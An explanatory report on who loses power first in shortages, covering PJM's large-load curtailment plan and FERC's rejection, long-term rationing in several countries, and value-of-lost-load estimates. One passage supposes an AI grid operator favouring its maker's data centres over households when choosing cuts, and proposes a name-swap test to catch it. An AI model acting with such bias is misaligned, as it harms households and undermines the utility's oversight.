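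PJM proposed a new category of service for sites of 50 megawatts or more that start up after 1 June 2027. Affiliated buildings within a mile of each other would count as one site, so a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting a campus into 49-megawatt pieces. A new site could connect without bringing any new generation, but any demand not covered by new generation would be the first to be cut. A 200-megawatt data centre with 120 megawatts of qualifying new capacity would have 80 megawatts exposed to these cuts. The data centre could also get cover from the "backstop" procurement, a special auction that PJM was planning.

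If PJM had foreseen too little supply to maintain its reserves, it would have told each local utility how many megawatts to shed, up to the uncovered demand of the new large loads in that utility's area. The utility would then have chosen which load to reduce, under a plan approved by its state. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, these cuts would have come before PJM called on the customers it already pays to use less ahead of an emergency. Households would have been cut off later still. The data centres could have switched to backup generators on site, according to a July summary by PJM (2026), so they would not necessarily have lost power. PJM also proposed a rate of compensation.

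In its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM told the public that the plan would reduce the risk of outages for residential customers. A less prominent part concerned their bills. From the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would have left out uncovered data centres when calculating how much capacity to buy, so households would not have helped to pay for capacity for them. But PJM would also have planned a grid without enough supply for everyone connected to it, and curtailment would have become a normal part of the service those data centres received.

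### Why FERC rejected it

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The Act "leaves to the states alone" any other sale, the commissioners wrote, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Most data centres buy from a local utility, which makes them retail customers. FERC objected that PJM's plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", as quoted in an investment newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

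PJM had expected this objection. It insisted that it would only specify the number of megawatts and that utilities and states would choose the customers. But in its July summary, PJM wrote that utilities "must implement" the service for new large loads without their own capacity, which left them little choice of customers. PJM also noted that FERC had accepted a comparable service in the Southwest Power Pool, where large loads can connect early if they accept interruption until enough generation or transmission is in place. The difference may be that the Southwest Power Pool offers its service to transmission customers, usually the utilities that supply the large loads, and so deals with the data centre only indirectly.

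Texas did not face this difficulty because most of its isolated grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction, and the state can regulate both the wholesale market and retail customers. The opposite outcomes in Texas and PJM are therefore better evidence of who has the authority to set the order of cutoffs than of whether data centres should be cut off first.

FERC did accept the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large loads. PJM can file a new plan, and states can write their own rules. Until they do, a household in Virginia and one in Ohio on the same grid could have different places in the cutoff order during the same shortage.

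Grid operators filed a further round of proposals with FERC on 16 November. FERC (2026) had ordered PJM in June to justify or change its treatment of large loads, and other grid operators were working on the same problem. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM now proposes to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and making costs clearer. A joint review might help PJM avoid connecting demand that it cannot supply, but it would not by itself settle who loses power if the supply is late.

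### Did data centres cause the shortage?

A good deal of evidence from PJM supports the argument that whoever causes a shortage should bear it. Data centres account for almost all of the forecast growth, and the shortfall widened even though generating capacity rose slightly between the two auctions.

However, a shortage also depends on how much new capacity is built. Only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades cleared the latest auction, according to Gayed, who blames the price cap. The auction cleared at the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, while a simulation without the cap gave a price of about $555. The cap kept bills down for existing customers, so they have benefited somewhat from a policy that may have discouraged new supply.

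The size of the problem is also uncertain, because some of the data centres have not been built yet. PJM had planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts in its backstop auction. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported an estimate by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies that the figure could have been as low as 630 megawatts by November, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads.

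PJM's starting date also fits the argument badly. Data centres that opened before June 2027 would keep their firm supply even though they had contributed to the shortage. Causation is a good reason to charge new data centres for the capacity they need, and many companies have already promised to pay. PJM's filing lists 38 data-centre companies that signed a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" new generation. But causation is a weaker reason for deciding whom to cut on a particular evening, because a megawatt used in an old data centre strains the grid as much as a megawatt used in a new one.

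### Do existing customers have a prior claim?

Some of PJM's critics would have prevented the problem by turning large loads away before they connected. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM can refuse large loads it cannot serve reliably, and commenters in the case wrote that PJM "can and must say 'no'" to such loads until there is enough supply. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the complaint. The critics argue that people who already depend on the grid should not become less secure because someone else wants to join it.

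That principle gives odd results when applied consistently. A new hospital or housing estate also joins a grid that others have paid for, and nobody proposes to cut it off before a forty-year-old shopping centre. Utilities generally have to serve newcomers on the same terms as existing customers, because a town could not grow otherwise.

A better version of the argument rests on consent. A company that accepts possible power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection has made a bargain similar to that of Entergy's interruptible customers in New Orleans. The Texas commission relied on this reasoning when it dismissed Crusoe's complaint about damaged servers. Households made no such bargain. The data-centre companies can reply that they have little real choice if the alternative is to wait many years for firm power. That reply is weaker because they can also build elsewhere, bring their own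 generation or install batteries.

### Must equal customers get equal treatment?

FERC's other objection is based on the rule that a grid operator may not discriminate unduly between customers, which in practice means it can treat them differently only if a relevant difference justifies it. PJM argued that new large loads are "not similarly situated" to others and form a separate class.

This might not persuade a regulator. If two identical 60-megawatt data centres, neither with any new generation, opened in May and July 2027, they would put the same strain on the grid in a heat wave, yet under PJM's plan only the July one would have been exposed. The Texas date also separates otherwise identical sites. Size thresholds separate nearly identical ones, since the Texas rule for large loads covers a 76-megawatt site but not a 74-megawatt one.

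Still, utilities don't treat customers equally now. They spare the car wash on the hospital's feeder, and perhaps the data centre on the high-voltage line, while they cut ordinary streets. Putting large loads on the list would remove one inequality even if it created another. A state could also base the order on which sites can safely do without grid power for a few hours, rather than on their age. The May and July data centres would then be treated the same.

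### Hospital records and backup generators

Some computing is as essential as a water pump. A data centre may hold hospital records or run the software that dispatches ambulances, and cutting it off could harm people hundreds of miles away, in a region with no power shortage.

The same building may also be training an AI model or serving advertisements, and the utility cannot tell from outside which servers are doing what. If hosting one hospital's records protected the whole site, every operator would have an incentive to host some. Customers who share a hospital's feeder benefit in the same way, but on a much smaller scale. The data-centre operator knows which work is urgent, so an order to give up a certain number of megawatts, as PJM proposed, would let it pause the training run and keep the dispatch software going. The Texas rule for sites that share a plant's connection requires them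 to be able to disconnect fully, so anything critical there needs backup power or a second location.

Data centres commonly have backup power, which is rare in homes. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that data centres using nearly 3,900 megawatts switched to their own generators on 22 July 2026 after a routine disturbance on PJM's transmission system, so a lot of this backup evidently works. The load they switched was larger than the Southwest Power Pool's largest cut in the 2021 freeze.

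But the data centres had switched to their backup generators without being asked, and the sudden loss of so much demand disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has since proposed rules, in a separate filing on 16 November, to keep data centres connected through such disturbances. The generators would be far more useful if they started in stages, on instruction, before a shortage became severe. However, fuel runs out, some sites may have less backup than they need, and diesel exhaust harms people nearby, a harm that federal emergency orders have begun to allow.

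Even so, the difference in backup is a better reason to cut data centres first than either causation or seniority, because it concerns what happens to people during the outage. A data centre with working generators mostly loses money on fuel, while one without them loses computing time and perhaps some hardware. In the Texas freeze, losing power at home could be fatal. It is hard to justify keeping an AI training run going while homes go cold during a long cut in dangerous weather. A one-hour cut on a mild afternoon is harder to decide, because most homes would be unharmed and a data centre might need much longer than an hour to recover its work.

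### The AI companies' own stake

Several companies that build AI are parties to this dispute. Google was to be a partner in Load Two in Texas. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House pledge. Any rule about new large loads will affect how quickly these companies can expand and how often their machines have to stop.

A utility might one day buy an AI operator, a system that issues control actions on its network, from a company that also runs data centres. If that system chose which loads to cut first, it would be deciding whether its maker's data centres lost power before people's homes did. It could favour the data centres even if the maker had done nothing improper, because it might have learned in training to treat computing as essential infrastructure. The utility would have trouble noticing this effect among thousands of other settings.

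A regulator or an elected board should set the order of priority, and the AI operator should carry it out. The utility could check for favouritism fairly easily by running the same simulated shortage twice and changing only the name of the data centre's owner.

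## How have countries shared out shortages that last for months?

Most of the rules described so far are for emergencies that end within hours or days. Some shortages last much longer, because power stations wear out, a drought empties the reservoirs or a foreign supplier stops deliveries. A government then has time to choose how to ration, and people have time to adapt to its choice. In each of the five cases below, a different claim to the supply came first.

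| Case | What ran short | Who goes without | Claim it puts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, mainly 2019–2024 | Electricity | Every area in turn | Equal hardship |
| Pakistan, since 2013 | Electricity, and the money to pay for it | Areas with the most theft and unpaid bills | Payment |
| Brazil, 2001–02 | Electricity | Nearly everyone above a small allowance | Equal effort, with relief for small users |
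| Germany, 2022 | Gas | Large industrial users, if it came to that | Need, then economic output |
| Cape Town, 2018 | Water | Households above a daily limit | Basic need |

### South Africa's timetable

Eskom, a state-owned company, supplies about 90% of South Africa's electricity. Its ageing coal plants kept breaking down, and by the second half of 2022 it was shedding load almost every day.

Eskom assigns each area to one of 16 groups, each with a published schedule, and announces a "stage" that sets how many groups are off at once. Each outage lasts two or four hours, plus up to half an hour for reconnection. At stage 4, an area is off for six hours a day. At stage 6, the highest that Eskom had used by 2023, it is off for nine hours a day. The schedules shift outages to different times of day so that every area loses the same number of hours over a month.

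The system shared out the power cuts almost equally, as it was designed to do. Mosillo (2025), in *The Inequitable Impact of Equal Rationing*, calculated that the average urban neighbourhood was scheduled to lose 1,545 hours of power in 2023, with a gap of only 50 hours between the neighbourhoods scheduled to lose the most and the least. Poor neighbourhoods lost no more hours than rich ones.

But the same hours without power caused more hardship in poorer neighbourhoods. Mosillo compared satellite images of 7,274 neighbourhoods on nights when their power was off with images from other nights of load shedding. A cut reduced the light by 38% in the richest quarter of neighbourhoods, and by a further 28% in the poorest quarter. This is probably because richer households had bought their own supply. A small solar system cost 70,000 to 150,000 rand, while the median household income was about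 63,000 rand a year. In a survey of Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg, 23% of people in the least poor neighbourhoods had solar panels or a generator, compared with 3% in poor ones.

Light between midnight and 2 a.m., when the satellite passes, is an imperfect measure of hardship because some of it comes from street lamps. If street lamps provide a larger share of the light in poor districts, those districts would darken more than richer ones even if nobody owned a generator. However, the gap narrowed when diesel was expensive, which suggests that generators in richer areas caused at least part of it.

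The government made solar panels cheaper with a tax incentive in 2023, but it helped only those who could afford the rest. Cape Town's government used a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant to reduce the power cuts for customers on the city's own network, who tend to be wealthier than those in the parts of the city that Eskom supplies directly. Mosillo cites an estimate by another researcher, Budlender, that this relief reduced deaths.

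People also objected that strictly equal cuts ignored need. Eskom's cuts reached hospitals, schools and police stations until the High Court ordered Eskom and the government to exempt them or give them another source of power. Many hospitals got generators, but these could not cope with the long hours without power in stages 4 and 6, and surgeons had to postpone operations.

South Africa has not had load shedding since 16 May 2025. By the end of November 2026, Eskom had about 6,600 megawatts more capacity than it needed, according to SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026).

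Eskom still cuts power to some customers through what it calls load reduction, switching off feeders where illegal connections overload the equipment. SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026) reports that Eskom's programme to end the practice covers 971 feeders and about 1.69 million of its 7.2 million customers. By Eskom's count, 102,551 customers were still affected in November, and it aims to reach zero by March 2027.

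Eskom has an engineering reason for these cuts, since an overloaded transformer can fail and leave a whole neighbourhood without power for much longer. But customers who pay their bills lose power along with neighbours who steal it, even though the country has electricity to spare. Eskom's remedies include smart meters and wider use of a free basic electricity allowance for poor households. Only 27% of the 2.1 million eligible customers have registered for it, so some people with illegal connections may be entitled to free electricity.

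### Pakistan's payment record

In Pakistan, how long a neighbourhood's power stays off depends largely on its payment record. Since 2013, distribution companies have sorted feeders by "aggregate technical and commercial losses", the share of electricity lost in the wires, stolen or not paid for. Feeders with higher losses have longer daily cuts. In September 2026 the energy minister, Awais Leghari, told a parliamentary committee that theft and losses were the reason for load shedding on about 3,500 of the country's 14,000 feeders, according to The Express Tribune's *Power companies faulted for crippling outages* (2026).

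K-Electric, the private utility that serves Karachi, set a daily limit on power cuts of six hours for feeders with medium losses and ten hours for those with high or very high losses. The national regulator, Nepra, checked 620 feeders serving nearly 2.37 million consumers, about half of them on very-high-loss feeders. Cuts on the very-high-loss feeders averaged 12 hours and 14 minutes a day, and 91% of these feeders exceeded the limit, according to *NEPRA orders K-Electric to end load-shedding* (Bhutta, 2026).

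The government's argument is partly about fairness. If the utility cannot collect the money for stolen power locally, honest customers elsewhere or taxpayers have to pay for it. Leghari told the National Assembly that ending load shedding completely would greatly increase the sector's losses, according to ProPakistani's *New Loadshedding Plan Finalized to Improve Bill Recoveries, Defaulters Doomed* (2026). The distribution companies put the impact at 500 billion rupees, according to Profit's *Nepra terms revenue-based load-shedding illegal, DISCOs warn of Rs500 billion impact* (2026).

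NEPRA, Pakistan's power regulator, objects to treating a feeder as if it had a payment record, because only the individual customers on it have one. It ruled in its *Order in the Matter of Show Cause Notice Issued to SEPCO* (2025), which concerned the utility for the Sukkur region, that utilities may shed load only for technical reasons such as a shortage of generation or an overloaded line. Under the law, rural customers and urban homes on separate feeders lose power first, followed by other urban customers except industry, then farms with a dedicated supply, industry, schools and hospitals, and finally defence sites. Within each group, the utility must rotate the cuts without discrimination.

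The legal order cuts homes before factories, so it isn't clearly better for households than the unofficial one. Karachi's payment rule has a similar result. About 72% of feeders there are exempt from load shedding, including every industrial feeder, according to The Express Tribune's *'72% of Karachi feeders free of loadshedding'* (2026).

The policy gives any one household very little incentive to pay, although its practical defence is that long cuts push people to do so. Suppose a feeder serves 1,500 similar homes. If one of them starts paying, the feeder's losses fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and that home's power cuts stay just as long. A family that already pays gets no shorter cuts for doing so. The Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre's *Electric Citizenship* argues that repeated collective punishment therefore weakens the incentive to pay, and that utilities use it because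 it is much easier than catching individual thieves.

Nepra also found in its own review that, after 12 years, losses had barely improved and many feeders were in the same load-shedding category as before, or a worse one, Business Recorder reported in February 2026. This doesn't prove that the policy had no effect, because losses might have risen further without it, but the improvement was small for 12 years of outages.

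There is better evidence for making theft physically harder. Ahmad, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied Karachi neighbourhoods where the utility replaced bare wires with insulated bundles, which are harder to hook a cable onto. Losses fell, the number of formal customers rose and load shedding decreased. Complaints about bills also rose, probably because more people were getting bills.

Nepra has had trouble enforcing its view. It fined five utilities 50 million rupees each, but K-Electric and the Peshawar utility won stay orders. It then fined the Sukkur utility a further 100,000 rupees a day, or 36.5 million a year, which is about a thousandth of the 36 billion rupees that its excess transmission and distribution losses cost in the 2024–25 financial year. The utility also said that the cuts it was fined for began in 2014 on the ministry's instructions.

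The conflict was still unresolved in late 2026. By early September, Nepra had ordered K-Electric to stop cutting whole feeders because of losses and to disconnect thieves and defaulters individually. In October, a parliamentary secretary defended cutting feeders over losses as consistent with the National Electricity Policy of 2021. In November, a resident of North Karachi asked the Sindh High Court to stop the practice. The resident's lawyer cited a Peshawar High Court ruling that utilities cannot punish customers who pay, but the judges dismissed the petition and told the resident to go to Nepra first, according to Express News' *سندھ ہائیکورٹ نے نادہندگی کی بنیاد پر لوڈ شیڈنگ کیخلاف درخواست خارج* (2026).

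Pakistan's government plans to punish smaller groups for electricity theft by switching off individual transformers instead of feeders, according to Geo News' *Govt plans transformer-level power control system to curb electricity theft* (2026). The system would cover around 190,000 transformers, with rules due by April or May 2027. Radio Pakistan's *Transformer-Based Load Management being implemented across KP* (2026) reports that the change has already begun in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. If a transformer serves 50 homes, one household's payment moves the loss figure by about two percentage points. Neighbours can also pressure each other more easily, but the other 49 households can still lose power because one steals.

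Pakistan also had an ordinary fuel shortage in 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz interrupted its imports of liquefied natural gas and raised the price of a cargo from $30 million to more than $95 million. Leghari said that the government had avoided running gas plants at peak hours, and accepted load shedding, to save on fuel, and that consumers would otherwise have paid an extra 6 rupees per unit.

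### Brazil's quotas

In 2001, Brazil's government instead let customers choose what to switch off. Hydroelectric dams supplied nearly nine-tenths of the country's electricity at the time. After poor rains and years of too little investment, the reservoirs in the southeast were only about a third full at the end of the wet season. The government considered rolling blackouts but chose quotas on electricity use, which lasted from June 2001 to February 2002. The south was exempt because it had plenty of water and the lines northward could not carry much more power.

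Most households had to use 20% less than their average for May to July of the previous year. Those that used 100 kilowatt-hours a month or less did not have to cut, and they earned a bonus of two reais for every real they saved. Larger users who missed their target paid a surcharge of 50% on consumption between 200 and 500 kilowatt-hours and 200% on anything above that. They also risked disconnection for several days.

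The surcharge rose steeply with consumption. A household that kept using 300 kilowatt-hours despite its target of 240 would have paid about 17% more. If a household kept using 1,000, its bill would have more than doubled. Large companies could trade their quotas, so a factory that could easily save power could sell its unused share to one that would find saving harder.

Electricity consumption in the rationed regions fell by roughly a fifth, and Brazil got through the crisis without rolling blackouts. Families unplugged freezers and replaced light bulbs, but they could keep their refrigerators on. Being able to choose what to turn off is a major advantage of quotas over scheduled blackouts, which cut power to refrigerators and swimming-pool pumps alike.

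Consumer groups and public prosecutors objected that the government was punishing people for its own poor planning. Several lower courts suspended the surcharges and disconnections, but the Supreme Court upheld them at the end of June 2001. Because the quota depended on past use, a large family that had always been careful had little left to cut, while a wasteful one could meet its target by turning off the lights in empty rooms. Rationing also reduced the distribution companies' sales, so the government later let them raise prices to recover the lost revenue, though the poorest households were exempt.

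### Factories or homes: Germany and China

Germany prepared to ration gas in 2022, when Russia was reducing its deliveries. The country's emergency plan has three levels. The government declared the first in March and the second in June, but never the third, at which the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator, would have decided who could use gas.

German law protects households, small businesses, hospitals and other essential social services, along with the plants that supply them with heat. The cuts would therefore have fallen mainly on industry, but the law does not rank one factory against another. Many companies wanted to know when they would be cut off relative to others. In May 2022 the agency told them there would be no fixed order, because the right choice would depend on where gas was short, how much was missing and how cold it was.

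It published criteria instead. It would consider how urgent the cut was, how large the site was, how much notice the site needed, what economic damage would follow, how long and costly a restart would be, and how much the public depended on the product. To apply these criteria, it collected data from roughly 2,500 of the largest consumers. The details matter because a cut can affect two plants that use the same amount of gas very differently. If a glass furnace cools with molten glass inside, the company may lose the furnace, while another plant might stop on Friday and start again on Monday.

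Case-by-case decisions can avoid much needless damage, but they give officials wide discretion and are hard for companies to plan for. They also reward companies that can argue convincingly that their products are indispensable. The chemical industry pointed out that it supplies almost every other industry, but many other industries could say something similar.

Germany avoided rationing gas by finding other suppliers and using much less. High prices drove much of the saving. From early 2023 the government subsidised 80% of a household's expected use, based on earlier consumption, and left the rest at the market price. As in Brazil, households still had a reason to save, but those who had used the most got the most help.

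Chinese authorities also put homes ahead of factories, and they have actually had to order factories to stop. In August 2022, a drought cut Sichuan's hydropower output by about half during a heat wave that drove up the use of air conditioning. The province told industrial users in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, then extended the shutdown. This freed a great deal of power quickly, and officials didn't have to compare individual factories. The shutdown hurt companies, their workers and customers elsewhere, while Sichuan kept sending hydropower to eastern provinces under existing agreements.

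Giving homes priority does not always protect them. In September 2021, during a coal shortage, power cuts in northeast China reached homes with little or no warning. Once factories have stopped using power, any further cuts have to fall on other users.

### Cape Town's slower taps

A water utility can reduce the flow to everyone without cutting anyone off. Cape Town did this during a drought that began in 2015. By early 2018 the city was preparing for "Day Zero", when it would close most household taps and people would queue for 25 litres a day at collection points.

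From February 2018 the limit was 50 litres per person per day. Engineers also lowered the pressure in large parts of the network, so that less water came out of open taps and leaks. In principle the reduction applies equally to everyone on a pipe, but homes on high ground can lose their supply first because the remaining pressure may not lift the water that far.

Where households kept using too much, the city fitted a flow limiter, a valve that usually let through 350 litres a day and then closed until the next morning. That is enough for seven people at 50 litres each. A couple would have had 175 litres each, while 12 people on a plot where a family shared its tap with backyard tenants would have had 29. The city let large households apply for more, which helped those who knew about the process and could prove how many people lived there.

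The city had first installed these valves to control debt, mostly in poor households. Residents of poor districts had objected to them for years before the drought, complaining that they broke down and left families without water. Using them to limit heavy users during the drought was easier to defend, but many wealthy owners could drill a borehole and keep watering their gardens.

Cape Town's total water use fell to about half its level before the drought, the rains returned in the winter of 2018, and the city avoided Day Zero. The limiters helped, but so did fear of Day Zero, higher tariffs and cuts to farmers' allocations.

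Electricity has no exact equivalent of low water pressure. A utility can reduce voltage slightly, but this saves little electricity. Smart meters that cap how much power a home can draw are closer to a flow limiter, but only some meters and the systems behind them support this.

### What a two-hour rule lacks

In July 2022 Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, questioned whether households should keep their full protection if gas stayed short for months. He argued that the European rules suited a brief, local disruption, and that a long one would damage industry so much that households would have to contribute too. Unions and welfare groups objected that people cannot choose to be less cold. But Habeck was right that the length of the shortage matters, because a factory that loses only a few hours' output when it closes for an afternoon may never reopen if it closes for a winter.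 Its workers would then have trouble paying for heat at any price.

South Africa's timetable kept the hours equal from month to month, unlike a fixed shedding list. However, nobody adjusted it as people bought solar panels, so a cut of the same length affected the rich less and less. Exemptions also need attention, because a hospital with a generator built for short outages can come off the critical list for one evening, but not for a year of stage 4 cuts.

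Emergency rules also give customers little to do but wait. Over a season, people can change how much they use, and a rule can reward them for it, provided the reward goes to the person who makes the effort. Brazil's quota rewarded each household separately. Pakistan's loss categories reward everyone on a feeder together, with poor results.

Finally, a rule for a two-hour outage doesn't need an end date or a way to appeal, because the outage is over before anyone could use either. In a long shortage, people need somewhere to report that 12 of them share one tap, or that they have paid every bill and still have no power for half the day. Someone must also have the authority to change the rule in response. Brazil's quotas ended after nine months, but Pakistan's loss-based cuts have gone on for 13 years, and the government and the regulator still disagree about whether they are legal.

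## What is a lost hour of power worth, and how much reliability should that buy?

Planners can make shortages rarer by adding more power plants and batteries. Customers would pay for these all year, even though the grid would need some of them for only a few hours. To decide how much to build, planners compare the cost of an extra megawatt of capacity with the value of lost load (VOLL), the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) not supplied during an outage.

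### How economists estimate it

Nobody sells protection from a single outage, so it has no market price. Economists can ask customers what an outage would cost them or what they would pay to avoid it. They can also look at what people spend on backup generators, divide economic output by the electricity used to produce it, or gather data on the costs of a real outage afterwards.

*Value of Lost Load Study Final Report*, by the consultancy Brattle, reviewed 11 earlier studies for Texas and concluded that surveys are usually the most comprehensive way to estimate the value of lost power. Their main weakness is that people may not know what an outage would cost them, and may not do what they say they would. Spending on generators reflects what people actually do, but it is a poor guide where outages are rare, because a generator may not be worth buying there even for someone who would suffer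 badly without power.

### The 2024 Texas survey

Texas's Public Utility Commission wanted an estimate of the value of lost load (VOLL) to help it develop a new reliability standard, so ERCOT hired Brattle to survey customers between March and May 2024.

Brattle asked households to imagine a company that could supply instant backup power during a specific outage for a one-off fee. Each household saw a price and answered yes or no. A household that accepted a low price then saw a higher one, and a household that refused a high price saw a lower one. Brattle varied the season, starting time and length of the outage, and used a statistical model to estimate the average amount households would pay.

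That amount was $7.03 for a one-hour outage and $11.72 for two hours, and it rose by $1.38 for each further hour up to 16. For a three-day outage it was $43.60.

Brattle asked businesses what an outage would cost them. Each business began with a detailed list covering lost work, overtime, damaged equipment and spoiled materials, minus any savings on wages or fuel. On average, small businesses put the cost of a one-hour outage at $1,268, and medium and large businesses put it at $7,413.

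All invitations went out by email and offered no payment. In competitive areas, where customers choose their electricity retailer, retailers gave customers' email addresses to ERCOT, which passed some of them on to Brattle, though 24 of the 144 retailers supplied none. Brattle invited 81,565 households in these areas, and 3.1% completed the survey. The rate was 6.8% among customers of five city-owned and cooperative utilities, but only 1.2% among businesses. Only 36 large businesses replied, so Brattle added 26 responses from a similar survey in the territory of the utility AEP Texas.

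A low response rate does not necessarily make the results wrong. Brattle reweighted the households' answers to match the state's population by income, electricity use, urban location, health needs and working from home, and the average for a one-hour outage barely changed. But reweighting corrects only for the characteristics Brattle measured. People without email, and people willing to spend ten minutes answering questions about blackouts, may differ from others with the same income.

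To get a value per MWh, Brattle divided the cost of each outage by the electricity that the customer would otherwise have used.

| Customers | Average use | Cost of a one-hour outage | Value per MWh | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1.8 kW | $7 | $3,964 | 30% |
| Small businesses | 1.9 kW | $1,268 | $666,907 | 3% |
| Medium and large businesses | 326 kW | $7,413 | $22,721 | 67% |
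| All customers | | | $35,685 | 100% |

Small businesses each use about as much power as a home but reported a cost 180 times as high, so their value per MWh is very large. They use only 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the overall average. Brattle acknowledged that its figure for small businesses was at the high end of the range in earlier studies. The 95% confidence interval for the overall average runs from about $25,000 to $53,000.

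The average also depends on which customers it includes. It rises to $61,394 if it excludes large industrial sites on the transmission system, which utilities rarely cut off. Brattle suggested that this figure may be more relevant as long as utilities keep sparing those sites. ERCOT still recommended about $35,000, because it knew of no other region that excluded such customers, and the commission adopted that figure for planning.

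Warning customers in advance cut the cost of a one-hour outage by about 45% for small businesses, 28% for larger ones and 23% for homes. But about half of the customers who would find a warning useful said they would need at least eight hours' notice, and utilities seldom know that early which customers they will cut off.

### What if software used these figures to choose whom to cut?

Suppose a utility has to cut 100 MWh. At the Texas values, the cut costs about $0.4 million if it falls on homes, $2.3 million on medium and large businesses, and $67 million on small businesses. Software that minimised this cost would therefore cut off homes first in every shortage, and would cut off businesses only when there were no more homes to cut.

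In practice, the software would have to choose among feeders, most of which serve a mixture of customers. Feeders don't supply the sites on the transmission system, and without those sites the value for medium and large businesses is $60,974 per MWh. Compare three feeders:

| Who uses the power on the feeder | Average value per MWh | Order of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Homes only | $3,964 | First |
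| Medium and large businesses only | $60,974 | Second |
| Homes 90%, small businesses 10% | About $70,000 | Last |

The homes on the third feeder would keep their power because they are near shops, much as some homes now keep theirs because they are near a hospital. A suburb with no shops would go dark first, even if many of its residents were old or ill. A programmer with no view about suburbs could produce this result by telling the software to minimise the cost of outages and giving it the official figures.

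### What the surveys miss

The most common objection is that willingness to pay depends on income. If two families would suffer equally in a cold house, but one can afford $20 to avoid it and the other only $5, a survey will record a fourfold difference in value. Brattle's own literature review found that income is a key factor in what households say they would pay, and that low figures may reflect a lower ability to pay.

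The Texas study combined all households into one statewide figure, so it doesn't rank rich neighbourhoods above poor ones. But a utility with local data could easily calculate a figure for each feeder, and the feeders serving the poorest households would then tend to come first on the shedding list.

The comparison between homes and businesses is also uneven, because Brattle asked households what they would pay and businesses what they would lose. Lost revenue was the largest part of the businesses' costs. The survey deducted work that the same company could make up later or at another site, but not sales that went to a competitor. If a café loses power for an hour and its customers go to the one across the road, the first café loses those sales, but the city as a whole loses much less.

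A hospital's losses in an outage are very different from its patients' losses. Public safety customers, a group that includes hospitals and fire stations, reported an average cost of $3,680 per outage, while the infrastructure sector, which includes refineries and data centres, reported $50,180. These figures are per outage, so they partly reflect the size of the sites, and they don't justify keeping a refinery's power on while a hospital loses it. Utilities evidently don't rely on such figures when they draw up lists of critical loads.

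The surveys also account poorly for deaths. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. Even if each person who lost power had been a separate household without it for three days, their combined willingness to pay, at $43.60 each, would have been about $200 million. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which puts 210 deaths at over $2 billion. Even if the outages caused only half of those deaths, the survey figure would be at least five times too low, without counting burst pipes or suffering.

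The design of the survey partly explains the gap. Brattle set its prices around what it expected households to pay, based on earlier studies, and the higher price was at most about 50% above that. A person who would pay thousands of dollars to keep a ventilator running could only answer yes. Households with health needs that require electricity were willing to pay more than others to avoid short outages, but about the same to avoid long ones. It's hard to believe that long outages don't harm them more than other households.

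Brattle warned against using its one-day and three-day values directly in disaster planning, because few people have experienced outages that long and because the costs begin to spread through the whole economy. Businesses had to imagine an outage that affected only their own site on a typical day, rather than one during a freeze that closes the roads and shuts down the water supply.

For homes, the estimated value per MWh falls as an outage gets longer, from $3,964 for one hour to $1,091 for 16 hours, and the three-day answer works out at roughly $340. That makes sense for inconvenience, much of which comes at the start, but not for the danger to the people inside, which grows as the house gets colder.

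### A planning average doesn't choose anyone

ERCOT's defence is that it recommended the figure for planning. Planners who use a single average to decide how many plants a region needs treat a lost MWh as equally costly whoever loses it, so the average gives no basis for putting homes ahead of factories on a shedding list, or poor homes ahead of rich ones.

A good reply to the charge that the value of lost load (VOLL) is inherently unfair to the poor is that planners have to use some figure, and refusing to name it would only hide it. If a region declines to build a plant that would cost $100,000 a year and prevent 5 MWh of outages a year, it has in effect valued those outages at less than $20,000 per MWh, even if no one calculated that figure.

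But nothing prevents someone from using the figures to decide whose power to cut first. Engineers who build an automated load-shedding tool need some measure of harm, and an official table of dollar values for each type of customer would be the easiest one to find. The commission could prevent this by stating that utilities may use the average for planning but may not rank customers by the separate values.

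### How many hours of shortage are worth accepting?

Suppose an extra megawatt of capacity costs C dollars a year, net of what the plant earns outside shortages, and VOLL is V dollars per MWh. Supply falls short for H hours a year. The extra megawatt can run in each of those hours, so it prevents H MWh of outages, worth V × H dollars.

If V × H is greater than C, the extra megawatt is worth building. Each addition makes shortages rarer, so H falls and the next megawatt is worth a little less. Planners should stop when the benefit has fallen to equal the cost:

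V × H = C, so H = C / V

The optimal number of shortage hours a year is the yearly cost of a megawatt of capacity (C) divided by the value of lost load (V). Minimising total cost gives the same result. If K is the amount of capacity and U(K) is the energy that customers are expected to lose in a year, total cost is C × K + V × U(K). An extra megawatt reduces U by H, the expected number of shortage hours a year, so total cost stops falling when C equals V × H.

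With an illustrative cost of $100,000 per megawatt a year, the Texas figures give very different answers.

| Value of lost load used | Dollars per MWh | Optimal hours of shortage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average without transmission-connected sites, one-hour outage | $61,394 | 1.6 |
| Average of all customers, one-hour outage | $35,685 | 2.8 |
| Average of all customers, four-hour outage | $13,340 | 7.5 |
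| Homes only, one-hour outage | $3,964 | 25 |

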